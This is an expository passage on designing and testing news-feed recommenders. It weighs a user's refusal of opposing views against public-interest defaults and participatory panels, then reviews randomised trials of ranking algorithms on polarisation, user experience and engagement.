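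In their study of X, Epstein and colleagues ask whether a feed should follow the values of its designers, the average user or each individual user. Nora's refusal raises that question, which has at least four defensible answers.

### Her considered wish is final

The argument from autonomy is that Nora's attention belongs to her. People can throw away a campaign leaflet without giving a reason, and she may have good reasons that the platform can't detect. Perhaps posts from the other side keep insulting people like her, or she has heard enough to make up her mind. Bodó and colleagues point out that diversity can compete with other values, including personal autonomy, and that in some studies exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

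One reply is that people's wishes are rarely as well informed as Nora's. Epstein and colleagues found that X's ranking was further from users' values than the users believed, so people may tolerate a feed partly because they misjudge it. But this is a reason to inform people, which doesn't apply to Nora because she is already informed.

A better reply is that her choices affect others. If thousands of residents never hear from the people who support the closures or the people who depend on the buses, the city may make a worse decision. But this is equally true of residents who read no news at all, and democracies don't usually force them to read it.

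The case for respecting the wish of someone in Nora's position is very strong. Respecting users' wishes is a much less helpful principle for everyone else, because most users have no considered wish about most subjects, and the platform still has to show them something.

### Editors or public bodies may set a minimum

The argument for a minimum of public-interest information is that public life requires it, whether or not individuals ask for it. Newspaper front pages have long given readers such information unasked. The Council of Europe has called on states to help expose people to diverse media, as Bodó and colleagues note, although states also have a duty not to interfere with the press.

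Whoever sets the minimum may have a stake in the outcome. If the city council defined fair coverage of the bus plan, it would be regulating debate about its own proposal. Independent editors or public broadcasters would be safer, but not everyone trusts them. In 26 countries with public service media, 37% of people thought these organisations had a positive effect on their country and 22% a negative one, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Opinion divided sharply along ideological lines in several of them, including Germany and the United States.

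A compulsory minimum of opposing views would override Nora's refusal and achieve little, because the platform can't make her read the posts it shows her. An experiment reported in *It ain't easy* also suggests that extreme diversification may make users less satisfied.

A minimum is easier to defend for facts than for opinions. The platform could tell every resident that the council votes on Thursday and link to the arguments on both sides. Nora would then know when to act and where to find the arguments, and her feed would still contain no posts from supporters of the closures. Somebody would still have to decide which votes deserve a notice and how to word it.

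### Variety is the default, but easy to refuse

A platform has to choose a default for its feed. If it chooses variety, indifferent users will mostly keep that setting, and people who object can turn it off. This default would reach many of the young social media users in the Dutch survey without forcing variety on committed partisans.

Defaults work largely because people don't change them, so keeping one is not the same as agreeing to it. This objection is valid, but it also applies to defaults that maximise engagement. Notes on snurb.info from a conference talk describe another risk, that diversity-oriented recommenders mostly help people whose news is already varied, while others find them patronising and presumably switch them off.

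Nora would switch off the default, and the platform would respect her choice. The public loses fairly little from this because she has already heard the other side's case, and exposure matters most for people who have not.

The default must still avoid manipulation, which means influencing people in ways that bypass their judgement. A useful test is whether the method would still work if the platform explained it to the user. A label reading "We include other views unless you turn this off" passes. The platform would fail the test if it secretly restored opposing posts after Nora had refused them, hid the switch, or asked her to reconsider every morning until she gave in. A single reminder before the vote seems fair if she can decline that too.

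Engagement-based ranking does badly on the same test. If a platform told people that it was showing them a post because similar posts had made them angry enough to reply, many would probably want it to stop. Keeping the current ranking is therefore not a neutral way to respect autonomy.

### Those affected decide together

A feed also affects people who don't control its settings, such as the bus passengers, the local newspaper and residents who will live with the council's decision. On this view, they should all have a say in the rules. Shared decisions may be more legitimate than rules set by a company, and they let people hear each other's reasons.

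The main danger is that a majority imposes its preferences on everyone else. Having a vote would do little for Nora if the majority voted to force opposing posts on her or, worse, to hide the views of an unpopular minority.

Shared decision-making is therefore best used to set defaults and minimums, with limits on what it can override. Residents could decide together what a new user's feed contains and which public notices everyone gets, while each person keeps the right to refuse opposing opinions. This would respect Nora's decision without treating it as a rule for the whole city.

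### Choosing as a consumer and as a citizen

Nora could consistently refuse the opposing posts and still vote for a varied default, just as people can support public libraries they never visit. When she refuses the posts, she is choosing as a consumer what to read this evening. Her vote is a citizen's decision about how news should reach a city whose other residents also vote.

Designers should therefore not treat a person's settings as a vote on public policy. They should also not assume that asking people as citizens will produce more public-spirited answers. The 2026 Reuters Institute survey asked what kind of news people preferred and then what kind others in society should mainly get. The two sets of answers were very similar. Most people did not seem to want different kinds of news for themselves and for others, though some may have wanted to appear consistent because the questions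 were asked back to back.

The wording of the question also matters. Respondents asked "What should other people read?" may answer as if they were supervising their neighbours. The question "What should a feed contain before anyone changes it?" is closer to the decision a platform has to make, and respondents who answer it are setting a rule that will also apply to themselves.

### How a city could make the decision

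Ekstrand et al. distinguish four levels of participation. In consultation, designers ask people for their opinions. Involvement gives people more substantial opportunities to contribute, and participation lets them guide the design and even set the agenda. In co-production, they have an equal say over the project's goals and outcomes. Ekstrand et al. also distinguish the power to do something within a system from power over the system. Nora's settings give her power within the system, and a seat on a panel with real authority would give her some power over it.

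Applied to local news in Nora's city, their approach might work as follows.

1. **Defining the problem.** Residents, bus passengers, journalists and engineers discuss what people need to know before a council vote. They consider whether a recommender is the right solution at all, since a weekly email might do the job better. Early participants can also name groups that the organisers have overlooked.
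2. **Designing the rule.** The panel decides what data the software may use, which posts qualify and how users can opt out. Engineers explain what is feasible, but they don't have the final word.
3. **Evaluating it.** Participants inspect sample feeds and help choose the measures of success. With full co-production, they share the decision on whether to launch.
4. **Reviewing it.** The panel meets again after the vote to look at what happened and change the rule if necessary.

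When engineers turn participants' ideas into formulas, they can lose distinctions that seemed obvious to the participants. Ekstrand et al. describe a project on fairness for people who post on social media and dating sites. The researchers took possible mathematical definitions of fairness back to focus groups and encouraged participants to formalise their own.

The panel also needs a way to settle disagreements. WeBuildAI, the project that matches surplus food with recipients, used a Borda rule. The panel could use the same rule to choose a policy directly. If 100 residents ranked three options, for example, each option would get two points for every first place, one for every second and none for a third.

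| Option | 40 residents | 35 residents | 25 residents | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity rule | 1st | 3rd | 3rd | 80 |
| Varied default that users can refuse | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 125 |
| One compulsory opposing post a day | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | 95 |

If residents voted only for their favourite, having no rule would win with 40 votes. The varied default, which nobody ranks last, wins under the Borda rule.

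But the outcome also depends on who writes the list of options, so a panel that can vote but can't control the list has less power than it seems to have. Suppose the organisers add "two compulsory opposing posts a day", and every resident ranks it immediately below the option of one compulsory post. With four options, a first place is worth three points. One compulsory post now beats the varied default by 195 points to 190, even though no resident has changed their ranking of the original three options or put the new one first.

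A donated box of food can go to only one place, so the people involved have to agree on where it goes. Feeds can differ from person to person, so a panel should only need to settle what users have in common, such as the default, the public notices and the definition of an opposing view.

### Representation, cost and token consultation

An open invitation will probably attract people who already care a lot about politics. In the 2026 survey, the 22% who preferred like-minded news were more likely to comment on news. If they were three times as likely as everyone else to volunteer for a panel, they would take 46% of the seats. Choosing residents by lottery and paying them would reduce this problem, though some would still decline.

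Organisations sometimes ask their own staff to speak for users. In one study that Ekstrand et al. discuss, researchers interviewed employees of the microlending platform Kiva about fairness. The employees, who dealt with lenders, borrowers and partner organisations, had widely varying ideas of what was fair. The study did not include the lenders who used the recommendations, because the researchers had examined their views separately. Staff can describe conflicts between groups, but they have interests of their own. AI-generated participants would be cheaper still, but Ekstrand et al. object that using them would defeat the purpose of representing people.

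Proper participation is expensive. Paying 60 residents £150 a day for four days would cost £36,000, before staff and venues. A large platform could easily afford that for one city, but panels in a thousand cities would cost £36 million and might reach incompatible decisions. Ekstrand et al. suggest starting with small systems and using what designers learn there to build larger ones.

The remaining worry is "participation-washing", in which a company uses a workshop to make a decision look democratic. Ekstrand et al. note that critics have found many AI co-design projects consist of little more than a single workshop or focus group about something designers have already made. Commercial pressure makes participation-washing more likely, because a panel may ask for changes that reduce engagement and revenue.

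Outsiders can check whether a residents' panel had real influence by asking what it had the authority to change. If residents could choose a button's colour but not the default ranking, they were at most consultants. The company should publish the panel's decisions, say which ones it adopted and explain why it rejected the others. It should also agree in advance on what happens if engagement falls, because otherwise it may drop the panel's rule at the next product review.

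## Testing a redesigned recommender on real users

Even if a residents' panel agreed on a varied default for Nora's city, that default might not leave people better informed, and they might stop using it. The best way to find out is a randomised trial, in which software randomly assigns some users to the new ranking and leaves the others, the control group, with the old one. Because the assignment is random, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the ranking rather than to the kind of people who like it.

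### What to measure, and for how long

A trial of the new feed needs at least five measurements.

| Measurement | Question in the bus example |
|---|---|
| Exposure | Did the report appear on the person's screen? |
| Consumption | Did they open it, and how much did they read? |
| Satisfaction | Did they think the feed was worth their time? |
| Public outcome | Did they know about Thursday's vote? |
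| Continued use | Were they still opening the app three months later? |

A large change in exposure can produce a very small change in the public outcome. Suppose the new ranking raises the share of residents who see the bus report from 20% to 60%. If a tenth of them open it and half of those finish it, the share of residents who read to the end rises by only two percentage points, from 1% to 3%. Some people will learn about the vote from the headline alone, so it makes sense to test residents' knowledge directly.

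Effects this small are hard to detect. If researchers compare two groups with a single survey at the end, a common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 SD requires about 400 people per group, and one of 0.03 SD nearly 18,000. Surveying the same people before and after the change reduces these numbers because it removes much of the variation between people.

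Users also need time to adjust to a redesigned recommender. They may click on unfamiliar sources out of curiosity for a week and then stop, or complain about them for a week and then get used to them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Tests of user-centred designs have usually been much shorter, and participants had only a single session to judge the feeds built from guided interviews.

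Researchers should also name their main outcomes in advance, a practice called preregistration. Otherwise they can measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that happened to improve.

### Getting from exposure to reading

Research on news recommenders often assumes that a varied feed leads to varied reading. Jannie Møller Hartley and Elisabetta Petrucci found this assumption in their review of about 32 articles, according to Snurb.info's conference notes, *The Assumptions Built into (Research on) News Recommender Systems* (2023).

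One reason to doubt it is that people's choices depend heavily on how a platform presents an article. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), researchers randomly varied the order of political articles and the number of likes displayed beside them. Top-ranked articles received 17.8% of clicks and bottom-ranked ones 7.8%. Articles with the most likes received 21%, and those with the fewest received 7.2%. A newspaper that few of Nora's contacts follow may well start with few likes and a low position, so a platform could include its bus report in her feed and still give her little reason to open it.

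In Park's logs from a news app, recommended articles looked more diverse than the articles people opened. The most common category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of opened ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap in how evenly the two sets were spread across categories was 0.29. Among users with at least five clicks, the gap was only 0.03 when Park compared equal numbers of articles. Nearly two-thirds of clicks came through the app's headline sections, so changing only the recommendation list would not have affected most reading.

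Several researchers have tried to close the gap with nudges, changes in presentation that make one choice more likely without removing the others. In his dissertation *Nudging news engagement*, Nicolas Mattis concludes that nudges work but have fairly small and uneven effects. A typical nudge might make people 1.5 times as likely to click on an article, raising a 4% click rate to 6%. In a one-week field experiment with environmental news, placing articles prominently and highlighting them led people to choose them more often, read them for longer and remember more. Reading time and recall are better evidence than clicks alone, because people can open an article and leave at once. VU Amsterdam, where Mattis did the research, also warns that nudges can have unintended side effects.

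Researchers can also change which articles people get. Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, ran a five-week trial in which 120 American readers received a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. The baseline version matched each reader's past mix of topics. The new version was also designed to match the balance of domestic and world news that the agency had published that day.

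The software builds the newsletter one article at a time, each time adding the article that gives the list the best total score. The score combines the reader's predicted interest with penalties for departing from the two targets. The penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the Calibration metric does. If the day's news were 60% domestic and 40% world, a newsletter with a 90/10 split would have a divergence of 0.31 and one with a 70/30 split only 0.02. The software therefore tolerates small imbalances but penalises large ones heavily.

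This ranking increased the variety of both what readers saw and what they clicked on. Sun and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the headlines of some added articles to connect them with readers' interests. Linking a story to one the reader had already opened worked better than leaving the headline alone or appealing to a general interest such as technology. The general appeals could be strained, as when a story about bright auroras on Jupiter became one about "technological advancements in space imaging". During a pilot, the model presented an article on a woman's death and an earlier one about management changes at 7-Eleven as two stories of "determination". The team then required articles to be more similar before the software would link them.

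*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes a live test on an established publisher's news site. Personalised recommendations spread both exposure and clicks slightly more evenly across the site's sections, which shows that personalisation does not always narrow what people read. However, this trial and the newsletter trial both used broad measures of variety, so neither shows that people will read views they oppose.

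### Five algorithms on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested outcomes much less directly related to clicks, mainly affective polarisation. This is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Stray and colleagues call a ranking "prosocial" if it aims to improve relations between groups. They wanted to make conflict more constructive rather than make everyone agree.

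Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X. When someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. For the control group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same delay. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the American presidential election and its aftermath.

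The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the control group or one of five algorithms.

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and personal experience.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict political stereotypes. One example in the software's instructions was that Texas produces more solar energy than California.
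- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of what a person saw each day, and matched them to topics already in that person's feed.

The first two algorithms differ by a simple formula. Uprank Bridging uses the average of six positive scores, B. The other version subtracts half the average score for divisive rhetoric, R, and half the average for toxicity, T:

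Score = B − ½R − ½T

Two passengers who depend on one of Nora's threatened bus routes might each write a post that tells a personal story and gives reasons, so both posts have a B of 0.7. One post is calm, with R and T both at 0.1. The other calls the councillors vermin, with R at 0.6 and T at 0.8. Uprank Bridging ranks the two posts equally. Under the other formula, the calm post scores 0.6 and the furious one scores 0.

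### Less polarisation, but a worse experience

Across all five algorithms, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group. The index combines people's warmth towards each side with how comfortable they are having friends from each. The difference in warmth, which had averaged about 40 degrees on a 100-degree scale, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States, this difference has grown by roughly 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth.

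That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because 1.5 degrees is less than 4% of the existing gap. The statistical evidence is also only moderately strong. The change in the index passed the usual 5% significance test, but the change in warmth alone narrowly missed it. The study had ten main outcomes, and even if no algorithm had any effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The result is more credible because all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction and earlier experiments found effects of a similar size. In one, Facebook users agreed to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, and the gap in warmth narrowed by about 1 degree.

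There is stronger statistical evidence that the new feeds made people's experience slightly worse. Participants reported whether they had made meaningful connections, learned anything useful, seen anything that affected them negatively, or seen content that was "bad for the world". An index of their answers worsened by 0.038 SD.

The table gives the results for each algorithm. An asterisk marks a result that passed the 5% test.

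| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042\* | −0.016 | −0.37\* | +0.48\* | −0.22\* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064\* | −0.46\* | +0.36\* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51\* | +0.01 |
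| Add News | −0.044\* | −0.068\* | −0.38\* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Headline result | −0.027\* | −0.038\* | −0.37\* | +0.32\* | −0.20\* |

Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation but the worst effect on users' experience, a clear example of conflict between a public benefit and what is good for users. But moving toxic posts down reduced polarisation almost as much, with no detectable harm to users' experience, so the conflict may not be inevitable. The trial was too small to establish which algorithm was best.

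Stray and colleagues found a small rise in general trust in other people, but no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, support for partisan violence or news knowledge. The result for news knowledge is disappointing because the team that designed Add News wanted to increase it. However, the test was crude. Participants judged whether five recent headlines were true, and the margin of error was about 0.09 SD either way. The study could therefore have missed a gain in knowledge three times as large as the fall in polarisation. The effect may also differ between groups, since knowledge scores fell by 0.15 SD among participants who were not Democrats. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

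People may have ignored the added news, or read it but learned little of what the five headlines covered. When the researchers announced the results, they had not yet analysed the text of the 196 million items they had collected.

### "Without sacrificing engagement"

The paper's subtitle claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". Daily use rose by 0.32 minutes (about 11%) on X, but fell by 0.37 minutes (about 7%) on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 11%) on Reddit. The percentages are large because people spent only a few minutes a day on each site in the monitored browser. A 7% loss of time would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

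Combined use of the three platforms fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%. The drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level, but it was when the researchers included people who had kept the extension for only two days. Likes, shares and other recorded actions did not change significantly overall. The results are consistent with both no loss of engagement and a loss of about 5%.

The paper presents its headline times as averages for all five algorithms, but they match its separate estimates for the two bridging algorithms to within a thousandth of a minute, possibly because those two started about a month before the others and dominated the calculation. A simple average of the five gives a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X, and falls of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit. Diverse Approval instead reduced use of X by half a minute a day, or about 17%.

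"Without sacrificing much engagement" would be a fairer summary. The rise on X is still important because it suggests that a company's own ranking is not always the best, even for holding people's attention. The researchers do not know why X differed from the other two.

### A trial of the researchers' values

The researchers chose two of the five algorithms, and the other three came from a competition judged by academics. Participants did not say what they wanted from a feed and had no settings to adjust. Challenging Stereotypes did use their survey answers about politics, but partly to find posts they would disagree with. The trial therefore provides evidence about public-interest ranking but very little about user-centred design.

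The worse experience might have been avoidable. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team acknowledges in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it "didn't really have a user testing cycle", and suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing. Some replacements may also have pushed out posts that people valued. Interviews or a small pilot could have helped distinguish these explanations before thousands of people received the feeds.

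A test of user-centred design would need another randomly chosen group, whose members could pick one of the five algorithms or adjust its strength. If they reported a better experience than people who were assigned the same algorithms, and polarisation fell by as much, user control would have served both users and the public interest. The test would also show whether most of them picked the ordinary feed. Several members of the team have since worked on MySky, where users can change such settings, but its user numbers can't replace a randomised comparison.

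### Why other trials found different effects

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested what seems the simplest remedy, turning the algorithm off. They gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

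A chronological feed changes many things at once, some for better and others for worse. Users saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences. These changes could have cancelled each other out.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook temporarily changed its algorithm after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud. These emergency changes reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed, so the trial may have made that feed look better, compared with a chronological one, than it would have in normal times.

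Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted a much narrower kind of content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which the journal *Science* published in 2025. They used a language model to check political posts on X for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

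The 1,256 participants kept their usual feed for three days and then had seven days of treatment. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. People in this group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group. In a parallel experiment, the researchers added hostile posts, and people became 2.5 degrees colder. These opposite results are good evidence that the posts themselves affected people's feelings. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but these effects had disappeared by the final survey.

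Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, but their experiment could have missed a fairly large one. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, about 16% less than the control group's 4.96%. The share they reposted was 38% lower. These differences could be due to chance, but the results don't show that a platform would keep all its engagement.

A trial on Bluesky took another approach, reducing the influence of a small number of very active, extreme users. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues reported it in *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election* (Nature, 2026). They assigned 2,000 American users to an engagement-based, chronological or "diversified extremity" feed for eight weeks around the 2024 election.

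After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw 57% more political posts than those with the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). They also came to believe that their network was more hostile to the other side. The diversified feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one. Its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more.

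The university's two accounts describe the diversified feed differently. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an algorithm that made toxic posts less likely to appear, made constructive ones more likely, and limited super-posters. In the Kellogg article, Brady says that the team made no top-down decision about content. The difference matters because a fall in toxicity would be an interesting finding if the algorithm only limited super-posters, but much less surprising if it selected against toxic posts directly. The word "diversified" could also mislead, because the feed gave less extreme users more room but did not select a range of political opinions. Nora could use it and still hear only from opponents of the closures.

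| Trial | What the researchers changed | Time with the new feed | Effect on political views or perceptions | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | 3 months | No significant change | Much less time on the platforms |
| X, 2024 | Far fewer hostile political posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change in engagement |
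| Bluesky, 2024 | Less influence for extreme users | 8 weeks | More accurate view of what others accept | More enjoyment after the election |
| Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | More bridging posts or news | About 3 to 4 months before the last survey | 1.5-degree smaller gap in warmth | Slightly worse experience, mixed effects on time |

Differences in how the trials changed people's feeds probably explain much of the difference in their results. The two trials that reduced polarisation either selected posts for how people talk about opponents or added carefully chosen news. Chronological order does neither, and it left polarisation unchanged. Showing fewer posts from people's own side also does neither, and it left polarisation unchanged in the earlier Facebook experiment on like-minded sources. This suggests that "more from the other side" is too vague a goal for designers, and that how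 posts are written matters at least as much as how many are shown.

The studies also differed in their participants. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds contained some politics, and about a tenth of what participants saw was hostile by the researchers' definition. Someone whose feed is mostly football has little hostility to remove. Bluesky's users lean left, and 62% of participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The Bluesky study also used an easier comparison, because its engagement-based feed was the researchers' imitation of a commercial algorithm, while the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the companies' own products.

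Finally, a short trial may measure an effect that later fades. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which single interventions, such as a conversation or an advertisement, narrowed the gap in warmth by 5.4 degrees on average, but the reviewers doubted that such effects would last. The much smaller effect of a new ranking could be worth more if it persisted, because the ranking operates every day.

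Habits from people's old feeds can also affect a trial's results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative, but did not affect affective polarisation. According to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), the researchers suspected that earlier trials had found no effect because a person's first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting influence. For example, if Nora had followed ten angry commentators because the algorithm recommended them, a chronological feed would still show her their posts. A trial that switched the algorithm off after that couldn't show what she would have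 been like if she had never used it.

### Phones, creators and revenue

Browser extensions let researchers test a ranking without the platform's permission, but they work only on computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge accepted only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Even so, before the new rankings began, half of its Facebook users spent less than three minutes a day on the site in the monitored browser, and half of its X users spent less than 15 seconds.

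Such limited exposure may explain part of the small effect on polarisation, and the researchers expect a larger effect if phone feeds were changed too. That seems likely, although it might also do more harm to people's experience. The engagement figures are harder to interpret. If someone disliked the new feed on a laptop and switched to the phone app, the extension would record a drop in use even if their total time on the platform stayed the same. People who preferred the new feed might also have moved time from their phones to their laptops.

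Extensions also can't show how people who post would respond. A few thousand participants are too few for a politician or newspaper to notice, so nobody had a reason to write differently. If a platform gave every user a bridging algorithm, the local newspaper might put more effort into calm explanations of council decisions, because they would reach more readers. Users who had become less hostile might also share posts that are less hostile with their friends. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to strengthen the benefits. But some creators would learn to imitate the qualities that the classifiers reward. The researchers had already dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly picked out long comments.

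Time on a site also does not translate directly into revenue. The extension rearranged posts but left advertisements in place, and the researchers did not measure what the changes were worth to advertisers. Over several years, people might leave a feed they find slightly worse, but a calmer feed might keep some who would otherwise have left. A company could test this by giving the new ranking to everyone except a small random group, waiting a year or more, and comparing how many people in each group still used the service and how much revenue they had brought in.
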